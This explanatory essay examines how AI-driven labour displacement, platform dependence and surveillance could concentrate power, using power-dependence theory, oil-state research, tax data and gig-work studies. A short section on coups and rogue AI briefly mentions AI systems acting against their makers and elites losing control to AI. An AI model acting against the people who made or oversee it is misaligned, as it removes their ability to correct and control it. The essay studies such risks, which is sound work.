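# How AI surveillance and dependence on platforms could concentrate power

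## What makes a population governable

A population is governable if it is likely to comply with those in power, such as governments and large companies, whether or not it agrees with them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make populations much more governable than they are now, according to some researchers and the head of at least one AI company. Power would then probably become more concentrated, with fewer people controlling the important decisions and fewer others able to stop them.

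The worry is that employers and states may come to need people's work less, and that dissent may become easy to trace. Work, income and information may also reach people through a few gatekeepers, meaning companies or state bodies whose systems they cannot avoid. None of this began with AI. Company towns, state newspapers and secret police all predate computers, but they were expensive and needed many people to run them.

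### Why rulers have needed cooperation

A ruler cannot collect taxes, guard the border and run the railways alone. The political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on this fact. In a 1973 book, quoted in Brian Martin's *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, he wrote: "Obedience is at the heart of political power." Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey and help, their skills, the habits and beliefs that incline them to obey, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six come from outside the ruler, even the ability to punish, since other people have to make the arrests.

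Sharp also observed that the more detailed a ruler's control is, the more help the ruler needs. A regime that wants to read everyone's letters, for example, needs many people to read them. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* treats this as a natural limit on past surveillance, because informants and analysts could process only so much information, and suggests that AI could remove that limit.

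Leverage is what people can withhold from rulers or employers. Its main forms are work, taxes, military service, votes, protest and leaving. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers did much to make them responsive to their people, because a state that wants an educated workforce and a motivated army has reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education. Protest works largely as a threat, since even a dictator has to consider the risk of an uprising. Leaving deprives the state of a worker, a taxpayer and a possible recruit, but it is an option only for people whom another country will admit. Votes count only while those in power respect the result, and the other forms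 of leverage help make it risky to ignore an election.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* also traces citizens' leverage to industrial strikes, broad taxation and mass armies, but it acknowledges that no single theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted. Rulers can also need people without having to please them. Plantation owners needed the labour of slaves and got it by force, and the slaves had no way to refuse without consequences they could not bear. According to Sharp, refusal succeeds only if it is widespread, holds up under repression, and runs through organisations that can act independently of the ruler. Without such organisations, he writes, the ruled majority "can be dealt with one by one."

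### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson offered a way to make this more exact. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without specifying over whom. Power, on his account, belongs to a relation between two parties. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

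P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

B depends on A more the more B wants the things A controls, and less the more easily B can get them elsewhere. Emerson specified only these directions and left the exact function to be found by experiment, so nobody can use the equations to calculate an amount of power. They are still useful for tracking what happens when one factor changes.

If a warehouse worker earns 3,000 a month, would get 1,000 in benefits without the job, and has no other possible employer, losing the job costs her 2,000 a month. She will put up with a great deal to avoid that, such as unpaid overtime or an instruction to stay away from a demonstration. If four more warehouses open nearby and are all hiring at 2,900, she would lose only 100 a month and have the bother of moving, so she will leave over any demand she minds more than that. Her alternatives have changed,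 although the first warehouse is as rich as before and she needs wages just as much. (Emerson makes the same point in a footnote, adding that the alternatives must be easy to take up.) But if all five employers consult the same blacklist, a worker on it again has no alternative but benefits.

The warehouse also depends on the worker, but the faster it could replace her, the less it depends on her. A hundred other applicants would weaken her position, and so would a machine that could do her job. Emerson called the difference between the employer's power over the worker and her power over the employer the "power advantage." AI could widen that difference by giving the employer a substitute for her or by leaving her with fewer alternatives.

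Emerson thought that lopsided relations tend to correct themselves, and that this can happen in four ways. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one controls. It can find other sources. It can make the stronger party value the relation more, usually by giving it status and prestige. Or the weaker parties can combine, so that the stronger one cannot play them off against each other. His example of combining is labour organising, which AI makes more difficult because a union gets its strength by denying the employer other workers, and it is much harder to deny the employer software.

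Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which people under pressure may revise their values until the demand hurts less. They feel better but remain just as dependent. A population's contentment is therefore poor evidence that it has power. The absence of open coercion is not much better evidence, because power in Emerson's sense exists whether or not anyone uses it.

Emerson meant his theory to cover communities and nations, but the two experiments he reported are evidence only about small groups. In them, people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Unlike a playmate or a loan office, a state can lock people up. The theory's definitions can cover this if we say that a person depends on the police to stay out of jail, but that makes them less precise.

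### Leverage, dependence and visibility

The claim about AI involves three quantities: leverage, dependence and visibility. People's leverage, in Emerson's terms, comes from their ruler's or employer's dependence on them. "Dependence" on its own will mean a person's dependence on a provider, that is, how much they stand to lose if that provider cuts them off, given the alternatives. Visibility is the chance that someone can trace an act or a statement to the person behind it.

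Emerson's equations leave out visibility, but how much of the power they describe anyone can use depends on it. An employer who wants to sack every member of a strike committee has to know who is on it. Visibility also affects whether the weak can combine, because people have to find one another and talk before they can refuse together, and a movement is easiest to break up during those early conversations.

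The argument then runs as follows.

1. AI does more of the work for which employers and states now need people, so people's leverage falls.
2. A few systems come to control access to work, income and information, so people's dependence on whoever runs those systems rises.
3. Software matches faces, messages and payments to names at little cost, so visibility rises.
4. People who have less to withhold, more to lose and less hope of going unnoticed comply more often, including with rulers they oppose.

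The first three steps are separate claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. For example, a country might keep nearly everyone in work and still watch them closely, or automate most jobs without monitoring its citizens' messages. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* ends with questions that would help assess a real country: who owns the productive assets, how far the state depends on ordinary people's labour and taxes, how hard it is for citizens to organise, and how many people must cooperate before the government can use force.

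### Coups, rogue AI and the slow route

AI-assisted coups are often discussed alongside this danger. Coups are quick, they have plotters, and they can succeed with very few people if everyone else stays out of the way. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and describes how someone in control of military AI systems might do the same to a much stronger state. Surveillance and dependence on platforms can concentrate power slowly, without plotters. A firm buys software to cut its wage bill, a city puts up cameras to ease traffic, a ministry moves benefit payments to an app, and each has a decent reason for doing so. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the gradual shift they describe does not require anyone to seize power deliberately.

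The other danger is that AI systems act against the people who made them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this misalignment. They distinguish it from misuse, where people do harm with AI on purpose, and from systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through an economy and a political system. They class the concentration of power as a systemic risk. A government that buys cameras to hunt its critics looks more like misuse, and Grey and Segerie accept that their categories overlap. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divides the risks a little differently in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He separates disempowerment by AI, disempowerment by governments that use force or coercion, and disempowerment through wealth so concentrated that citizens lose their economic leverage. Surveillance is mainly relevant to government coercion, and the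 displacement of workers is mainly relevant to the loss of economic leverage.

The slow route could lead to either of the sudden ones. Great wealth buys political influence, which makes a later seizure of power easier, and a public that cannot tell what is going on will not resist it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the people at the top might eventually lose control to AI systems as well. 80,000 Hours limits its profile to cases where some humans end up in charge, but acknowledges that the two outcomes are not clearly separate.

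### Who makes the argument

Kulveit and colleagues mainly emphasize leverage, particularly the leverage citizens lose when states stop needing them. They argue from incentives and historical analogy, and acknowledge that the effect is hard to picture because no society has yet gone without human participation.

80,000 Hours is more concerned with what a small group could do with a large AI workforce. Running Amazon takes 1.5 million people, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Leaders with enough AI might no longer have to persuade so many people that an enterprise is at least tolerable. The 80,000 Hours profile divides the ways power could concentrate into power grabs, economic forces, and "epistemic interference", meaning anything that damages most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. Experts consulted for the profile disagreed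 about which matters most. Epistemic interference is the least studied, and 80,000 Hours doubts that it would produce extreme concentration by itself.

The World Bank wants poorer countries to adopt AI, and one of the main messages of its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is that AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. But the report also warns that a handful of companies control the most advanced models, chips and data centres, which creates risks of dependency. The chapter *AI's Political Impact* sorts shifts in power along four axes.

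| Relation | Where power comes from |
|---|---|
| Between countries | Control of chips, data centres, cloud networks, data and critical minerals |
| Between governments and corporations | Firms' hold on frontier technology; governments' authority over markets, regulation and procurement |
| Between corporations and individuals | Concentrated markets that leave users and workers little room to push back |
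| Between citizens and states | The state's capacity to watch people, influence them and shape public discussion |

Dependence and visibility belong mostly to the bottom two rows, but the rows affect one another. For example, technology companies hold a lot of personal information, and governments increasingly ask them for it, so a company's power over its users can also give a state power over its citizens. The Bank draws much of its evidence from past events, such as court rulings on ride-hailing apps and sales of surveillance equipment. Its case is therefore better supported than the other two, but also narrower, because the Bank does not claim that these developments together amount to a lasting loss of popular control. The Bank writes in the chapter that AI "does not determine political outcomes on its own."

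### The main doubt

The best reason to doubt that AI will concentrate power is that it gives citizens new tools too. In Ukraine, Transparency International's DOZORRO project applies machine learning to public procurement records to flag suspicious tenders. Since 2017 it has reviewed thousands of them and, by the Bank's account, helped save billions of dollars of public money. 80,000 Hours grants that if competition between AI companies stays strong, ordinary people will keep getting better models, which could narrow the gaps between them and the powerful. Institutions may also adapt. Voters, the press, civil society and most of today's elites all stand to lose if power passes to a tiny group, and they now have some power to prevent it. Governments might also tax the gains from automation and share them out.

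The Bank expects AI to strengthen accountability where the rule of law is robust and to amplify authoritarian tendencies where it is weak. But *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that parties, courts and civil society get part of their strength from the same material leverage that AI may weaken. If so, good institutions help a country but don't guarantee that its government will stay accountable, and much depends on whether the country adapts while its citizens can still put pressure on the government by refusing to cooperate. DOZORRO also depends on working institutions, because a regulator or the police still have to act on the crooked tenders its software flags.

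## When rulers and employers no longer need people's work

Employers and governments would miss people's work sooner than anything else most adults can withhold. They would miss it less after labour displacement, in which machines replace human work and leave people with fewer jobs or lower pay. Kulveit and colleagues and *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, describe much the same chain of events. AI takes over work, income moves from workers to the owners of the machines, and governments collect more of their tax from those owners. Strikes lose their force, and governments have less to gain from keeping their citizens healthy, educated and free.

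### From wages to profits

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could break this pattern because it may come to compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move into. Companies would adopt it even if their managers had qualms, because a competitor without qualms could undercut them. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas an engineer takes years to train. Employing a person also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, few of which have an equivalent for software. People who expect a machine to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, so skilled humans may become scarcer before the machine is ready.

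When a company replaces a clerk with software, some of the clerk's salary goes to the company's shareholders and some to whoever sells the software, the chips and the electricity. Customers get a share if competition forces prices down. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, expects the owners to do best, because the returns to AI come from controlling access to it, and a university degree doesn't give a worker that control.

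In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, while there are still many tasks that only people can do, and then collapse before automation is complete. A few years of rising pay would therefore not refute the argument.

Strikes would lose force before employers stopped needing workers altogether. A strike works when the employer's losses force a settlement before the strikers run out of money. Suppose the workers at a bottling plant want a rise that would cost the company 1 million a year, and a full walkout costs it 50,000 a day in lost profit. After 20 days the strike has cost as much as a year of the higher wages, and a sensible manager will probably have settled before then. If machines can keep three quarters of the plant running, the daily loss falls to 12,500, and the strikers have to hold out for 80 days to do the same damage, while their savings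 run down as fast as before.

Partial automation can also help some workers. If ten technicians maintain all the machines in the plant, those ten can stop it, and they may get a better deal than four hundred bottlers did. *The Intelligence Curse* says people may keep manual jobs until robots improve, so electricians, for example, could keep or even gain leverage for a while. But they would be bargaining for themselves, and a government could meet their demands without meeting everyone else's.

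### What the state stands to lose

Governments in rich countries raise a large part of their money from work. Across the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, social security contributions brought in an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax another 23.7%, according to *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (OECD, 2025). Some personal income tax falls on dividends, rents and pensions. *Disentangling Personal Income Tax Revenue in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2025) split the tax by source for 29 members and found that about 70% came from employees' earnings (6.0 of 8.6 percentage points of GDP). If the same share holds across all members, income tax on employees brought in about 16.5% of tax revenue, and work brought in roughly 42% altogether. Taxes on company profits brought in 11.9%.

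Consider a state with this mix that collects 100 a year. It gets 42 from work, 12 from company profits, 31 from taxes on what people buy and 15 from everything else. Suppose that AI halves the country's wage bill, and with it the revenue from work, and that the government makes up the missing 21 by taxing profits. Profits now bring in 33 and work brings in 21. (Taxes on purchases would probably fall as well, since people with less pay buy less, and the state would then have to lean on profits even more.)

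The government has as much money as before, but the returns on its spending have changed. A training programme that costs 3 a year and raises wages by a tenth used to bring in an extra 4.2 in taxes on work, but now brings in only 2.1, less than it costs. If the government spent the same 3 on power stations for data centres, and this raised profits by a tenth, it would once have collected an extra 1.2 in taxes on profits and would now collect 3.3. A month-long general strike used to cost the treasury 3.5 in taxes on work and another 1 in taxes on profits, because idle companies earn nothing. It now costs 1.75 in taxes on work, plus the tax on any profits the machines cannot earn without people.

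*The Intelligence Curse* applies this reasoning to much of what people value in a modern state. Schools, public transport, fair courts, free speech and safety nets all help citizens earn more, and a government that taxes those earnings recovers some of its spending. Parents without wages cannot afford school fees, even if they prefer human teachers, and a state that gains nothing from educated workers has little financial reason to cover them. The essays make this point in response to the common argument that people will always want other people for certain jobs, such as teaching.

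So far this shift has not shown up in total tax revenue. The OECD (2025) reported that taxes on labour drove its members' average revenue to a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and that social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries. Personal income tax shows a slight movement the other way. Between 2011 and 2023, the share from employees' earnings fell in 19 of the 29 countries the OECD examined, usually because capital income contributed more. Even so, income tax on employees rose as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29.

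*The Intelligence Curse* suggests that the danger will have arrived when ordinary states' revenue looks less like the OECD average and more like that of Norway, which gets about 30% from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. The United States, where many leading AI companies are based, is far from meeting this test. Taxes on company profits supply 8.6% of its tax revenue, while personal income tax and social security contributions together supply 63.5%. The test could also give a false alarm. Corporate tax rose from 12.4% of tax revenue worldwide in 2000 to 17.8% in the figures reported by Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* (2025), and much of that period came before AI could replace many workers.

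### The comparison with oil

No state has yet been funded mainly by AI, so the argument relies on a comparison with oil states. A rentier state gets most of its money from a source such as oil and therefore needs little tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what happens when a government depends less on its people. They say that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

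Norway and Equatorial Guinea show how differently oil wealth can turn out. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and Norwegians are among the best-off people in the world. In Equatorial Guinea the president's small circle keeps the money, most people live in extreme poverty, and 109 of every 1,000 infants died in 2010. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that Norway succeeded because, before it found oil, it had a stable democracy, a capable civil service with little corruption, and a press that kept watch on both.

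One reader of the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected to comparing Norway with the Congo because the two countries differ in too many other ways, and the same is true of Norway and Equatorial Guinea. Norway is also a poor example of a state that can do without its people's money. Personal income tax and social security contributions still supply 45% of its tax revenue, compared with 29% from taxes on company profits, so a general strike would hurt the treasury badly.

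Larger samples help with this problem. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and checked whether its fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other crops did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the proceeds go to private sellers.

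Oil's effect on democracy was much weaker in richer countries. Ross's model predicted that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also tested the mechanism that matters most for the AI argument, that people who pay little tax demand little say in government. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits tended to be more democratic. But when he controlled for this, the estimated effect of oil on democracy shrank by only 17%, so taxation explains a small part of it at most. His measure also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on wages, so a state that lived off taxes on AI companies would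 look like one that taxes its citizens in the normal way.

Comparisons between countries have a more basic weakness because countries like Kuwait and Denmark differ in much besides oil. It is safer to compare each country with itself as its oil income rises and falls. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used much longer historical records and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. In many of the tests, they became more democratic.

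Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, which start in 1800, and agreed that there was no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before the 1970s. After 1980, however, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Their explanation is that, until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, which gave rulers a large income to spend on patronage.

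Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that even this later effect is general. They find it overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and it disappears when they correct for survivorship bias, the distortion from studying only the cases that lasted. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while major oil producers.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one *The Intelligence Curse* makes. Government oil revenue has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but there is little sign that it turns rich democracies into autocracies. If Andersen and Ross are right that it matters who receives the money, AI today looks more like oil before nationalisation, because the profits go mainly to private companies. Power might then pass to the owners of those companies, which would be a different problem from a government that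 ignores its citizens.

AI could also be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, and it has to plan for when the oil runs out. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that neither limit would apply to a state whose machines could do all of those jobs. We cannot test this argument by looking at oil states, because none of them has ever been able to do without people.

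### Why displacement could make people harder to rule

People without jobs cannot strike, but they can revolt, and they have less to lose by it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, turned this into a simple condition. Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, so that everyone else lives on 1 − θ. If everyone else revolts, they take over the whole economy, but the upheaval destroys a share μ of its output and leaves them with 1 − μ. Revolt pays when

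1 − μ > 1 − θ, or more simply, θ > μ.

Suppose national income is 100, the rich get 50 of it, and a revolt would destroy 60 and leave the remaining 40 to the rest of the population. The rest already have 50, so they don't revolt. Then AI displaces workers and the share of the rich rises to 70. The others now have only 30, so they would gain 10 by revolting.

Displacement by itself therefore gives rulers more to fear, which would give them reason to offer more generous benefits or even political rights. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites under threat sometimes extend the vote because people don't believe a promise of money that the elite could break once the protests ended.

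For the argument about AI to work, revolt must also become more costly or more likely to fail. The basic condition assumes that revolts always succeed. If a revolt succeeds only with probability p, and failed rebels lose everything, it pays when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

The left-hand side is also the least that a ruler has to leave to the population to keep it from revolting. With μ at 0.6, this minimum is 40 out of 100 if a revolt is certain to succeed, and 10 if its chance of success is one in four. A ruler who can spot organisers early, or send machines to break up a crowd, could therefore leave people much poorer than before and still be safe. AI could also raise μ, for example if the owners of automated factories could disable them remotely and leave the rebels with scrap.

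Oman offers some evidence that the threat of revolt can protect people even when the state does not need their taxes. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two political scientists whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length, compare it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades and took in a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, however, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in most of the Gulf monarchies, and especially Oman, spent on welfare to buy off credible threats of revolt.

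*The Intelligence Curse* argues that this probably would not protect people from a ruler with advanced AI. A regime that has made concessions can return to repression, and is more likely to do so if it can detect nearly every plot and has cheap armed drones to use against an uprising. Such bargains can last, as the Omani concessions did for four decades, but the sultan's subjects could still threaten him throughout that period. The essays argue that AI might remove that threat. Figures on jobs and wages cannot settle whether it would, because that depends on surveillance and policing.

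### How much work AI has displaced

Pay has been shrinking as a share of income in the United States. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share that stayed at around 60% for over a century, but they use a different measure, so the two figures do not show a ten-point fall.

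The American figure fits the claim that income is moving to owners, but it does not show that AI is the cause. Profits can also grow faster than pay when companies face less competition or demand is unusually strong, and labour's share of income can fall without anyone losing a job.

Early displacement is more likely to show among young workers, because a company can stop hiring beginners more easily than it can sack experienced staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) at Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no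 discernible fall in total employment. Head Topics (2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do little.

The American and French findings are compatible if companies are keeping their staff and hiring fewer beginners. The Canadian finding suggests that something else, perhaps a weak job market, explains at least part of the fall in youth hiring. It is reasonable to conclude that AI has begun to make it harder for some young people to start a career, and that most workers have not yet lost their leverage. None of these studies shows anything close to the halved wage bill in the example above. But they cover years when AI could do much less than it can now, so they are a poor guide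 to how fast AI will displace workers from here.

### Votes without wages

If AI put most people out of work, they would still have their votes. They would greatly outnumber the owners of AI companies and would have strong reason to elect a government that taxed the profits and shared them out. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have no jobs and so cannot strike, and politicians who try to cut pensions often regret it. Evidence from oil-producing countries also supports this argument. *The Intelligence Curse* itself cites research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not.

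But pensioners may owe some of their security to other people's work. They have children with jobs, and they live in countries where a government that cancelled an election would face strikes and a collapse in tax revenue. Without that protection, Kulveit and colleagues argue, elections could continue but matter less, especially if ministers came to rely on AI systems to draft laws and assess which policies were possible.

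*The Intelligence Curse* also argues from history that institutions tend to follow material incentives in the long run. It borrows an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power then spread more widely and inequality fell. On this view, industrial states' need for educated workers helped democracy in much the same way. The essays acknowledge that culture and institutions are slow to change. Such examples also span centuries, so they are weak evidence about whether an established democracy would last for thirty years after its voters stopped earning wages.

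A vote to share out the profits might also be hard to carry out. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a country which taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind rivals that let the companies reinvest that money. This objection would be strong if every country were competing as hard as it could, but rich countries already differ widely in how much they tax, and the high-tax ones haven't collapsed. In 2024, tax revenue was 45.2% of GDP in Denmark and 25.6% in the United States.

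Kulveit and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if the redistribution worked. A government funded by taxes on wages needs people to keep working and paying. If it instead supports them out of AI profits, they depend on the government, and it can threaten to stop the payments. People could still vote against it, but they would risk losing their payments if whoever runs the payment system found out and objected.

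## Platforms and software that decide who gets work and income

Millions of people already earn their living through systems that can cut them off at any moment. Uber manages about 9 million drivers worldwide with software that assigns rides, sets fares and controls whether a driver's account stays open, according to *AI's Political Impact*. Using software to hire, assign, monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers is called algorithmic management. It is most advanced on platforms for driving, delivery and online piecework, but other employers use it too. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) reports that companies judge performance by scanning data such as badge swipes, emails, browsing histories, keystrokes and rest times, and that employers can also monitor workers' social media and their attempts to organise.

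### From sign-up to deactivation

A woman who wants to drive for a ride-hailing company uploads her driving licence, her insurance papers and a photograph of her face. The company may ask for new photographs later to check that nobody else is using her account. She can see whether she has passed, but if the software fails to recognise her, she is unlikely to find out why, and she cannot work until someone corrects the mistake. She also has to accept the company's terms. In many countries these make her an independent contractor, which lets the company avoid obligations on minimum wages, safety and social security, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026).

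When an Uber driver goes online, her phone sends the company her location and the app offers her a trip. Uber records how often she accepts and cancels trips, how quickly she responds and how she drives. It also sorts drivers into performance categories and gives priority to those in the higher ones. The app doesn't show her why she was offered the trip or who else could have had it. She can refuse it, but she risks dropping into a lower category. A Dutch court found that Uber's categories had "a disciplining and instructing effect", much as a manager's orders would.

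The fare depends partly on a forecast of demand, and it can change from one minute to the next. A driver can look up what she earned on each of her own trips, but the company has the records of every driver's trips. It can therefore check whether she gets less than others for the same work, while she lacks the figures to prove that her pay is unfair.

Passengers rate a driver after each trip. If her average falls below a threshold, the company may close her account, which platforms call deactivation. It can also do this after a complaint or if it suspects fraud. Whether she gets the account back depends on the company, and Human Rights Watch reports that workers often have no effective way to challenge a suspension. People who work for a subcontractor may also be unable to use an appeals process, as Fairwork (2026), a research project that rates platforms on how they treat workers, found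 among food couriers in Germany. Germany is still writing the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law.

Many of these workers have little to fall back on when the work stops. Human Rights Watch's *Platform Economy Runs Inequality and Sidesteps Labor Rights* (2025) reports that 127 platform workers surveyed in Texas earned a median of $5.12 an hour after expenses, including tips. That is nearly 30% below the federal minimum wage, although the sample was not random and may not be typical. In Brazil, Fairwork (2025) found that low pay and debt were common on the ten platforms it rated. A driver who has borrowed to buy a car still owes the instalments after her account closes. Graeme Franes, who delivered food by bicycle in Scotland, could not work for six months after an attack left him with a broken arm, and he had to rely on friends and family.

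When software helps decide promotions, a clerk who is passed over may find that nobody at her workplace, not even her manager, can explain why. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that employers often rent their software from another company, which may in turn rely on a third company's model. Different companies then hold the data, the documentation and the expertise.

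Human supervisors can treat workers worse than algorithms do. A foreman can give the best shifts to his friends, or the worst ones to a woman who turned him down, without recording his reasons. *AI's Political Impact* argues that algorithmic management can be fairer in some respects, because it is easier to scrutinise a rule that applies to everyone than one person's whims. But scrutiny requires someone to see the rule, and at present workers mostly can't. If they could read it and challenge it in front of a human being, it would probably protect a union organiser or an opposition voter better than a foreman would. Keeping the rule secret would make it easier for the company to get rid of them, since it could always blame a low score.

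### How far pay falls when workers cannot leave

Economists call a market with a single buyer, or a few dominant ones, a monopsony. In a labour market the buyers are employers, and their power over pay depends on how readily workers leave when pay falls. The usual measure is the elasticity of labour supply, written ε. If a company loses 4% of its workers when it cuts pay by 1%, ε is 4. If it loses only 1% of them, ε is 1. A company that sets pay to maximise its profit will offer

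wage = marginal product × ε / (1 + ε)

where the marginal product is what one more worker would add to its revenue.

The formula follows from the cost of hiring one more person. Suppose a delivery company has 100 couriers, pays them all the same rate, and would take in an extra 20 an hour with one more. If ε is 4, it must raise pay by 0.25% to attract that courier. At a wage of 16, the raise is 0.04 an hour for each of the 100 existing couriers, or 4 in total. The new courier therefore costs 16 + 4 = 20 an hour, which equals what the courier brings in, so the company has no reason to hire anyone else or to pay more. The wage stays at 16, or 80% of what the courier brings in.

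If ε is 1, the company must raise pay by 1% to attract one more courier. At a wage of 10, this costs an extra 0.10 an hour for each of the existing 100 couriers, or 10 in total. Adding the new courier's own wage of 10, the hire again costs 20. The wage settles at 10, or 50% of what the courier brings in. Couriers are as productive as before, but they earn less because they are less likely to leave.

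Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated ε for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and researchers post small tasks for anyone to do from home. They used machine learning on a large set of real tasks to separate the effect of payment from other differences between tasks, and reanalysed five experiments that had set payments at random. Both methods gave an ε of around 0.1, so someone who cut the payment for a task by 10% would lose only about 1% of the workers. One would expect a higher figure, because workers can switch tasks in a few clicks.

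With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a wage of 9% of the marginal product, or 1.82 an hour for the couriers. Workers on the site probably get more than this, because the formula assumes that whoever posts a task knows ε and pushes the payment down as far as is profitable, while many probably just offer the going rate. The estimate also covers only the power of the people who post tasks. Amazon, which runs the site, can also close a worker's account.

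Workers with particular skills seem to do much better. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied platforms for short-term remote work and found that workers kept a substantial share of the surplus (the combined gain to worker and client from a job), even though there were many more job seekers than jobs. Clients have to spend time searching for someone suitable, and one worker is not a perfect substitute for another, so a client who has found a good web designer will pay something to avoid looking for a new one. Clients rarely care who does a small task such as tagging a photograph. If AI makes designers easier to replace too, their pay could become more like that of people who do small tasks.

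The formula also assumes that everyone gets the same rate, but software can set a different one for each person and trip. A company that could estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept could offer exactly that. It would hire more drivers, because it could raise one driver's pay without raising everyone's, but each would earn only just enough to stay. Drivers would struggle to tell whether a company was doing this, since they see only their own fares.

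### Data labellers and other online workers

Data labelling is tagging images, text or video so that AI systems can learn from them. A few companies, such as Scale AI, Sama, CloudFactory and Appen, hire labellers from around the world, and the World Bank treats the industry as a clear case of monopsony. A 2023 investigation in Kenya, which the Bank cites, found some labellers earning between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. Their work included reviewing graphic content. Labellers also face late or withheld payments and platforms that shut down without warning. If labellers organise, the companies can move the work to another country at fairly low cost.

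Low pay alone does not prove a monopsony. Fairwork (2025), in its ratings of online work platforms, cites an estimate that 154 million to 435 million people work online. With so many people available, pay for simple tasks would probably be low even if hundreds of companies competed to hire them. The result for labellers is much the same, but the remedy would be different, because breaking up the large companies would not make workers harder to replace.

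Fairwork gave 16 of these platforms a score out of ten, with points for things like paying on time, clear contracts and a proper appeals process. Three platforms scored 8 and two scored 7, so the Bank's summary that none met basic standards is too sweeping. Four could show that most of their workers earned at least the local minimum wage, and eight had an appeals process and a person workers could contact. None bargained collectively with its workers. The best-known international platforms did worst, with Upwork scoring 1 and Freelancer and Amazon Mechanical Turk scoring 0. A zero means that Fairwork found no evidence that the platform met any of the standards, which is not quite the same as evidence that it broke them.

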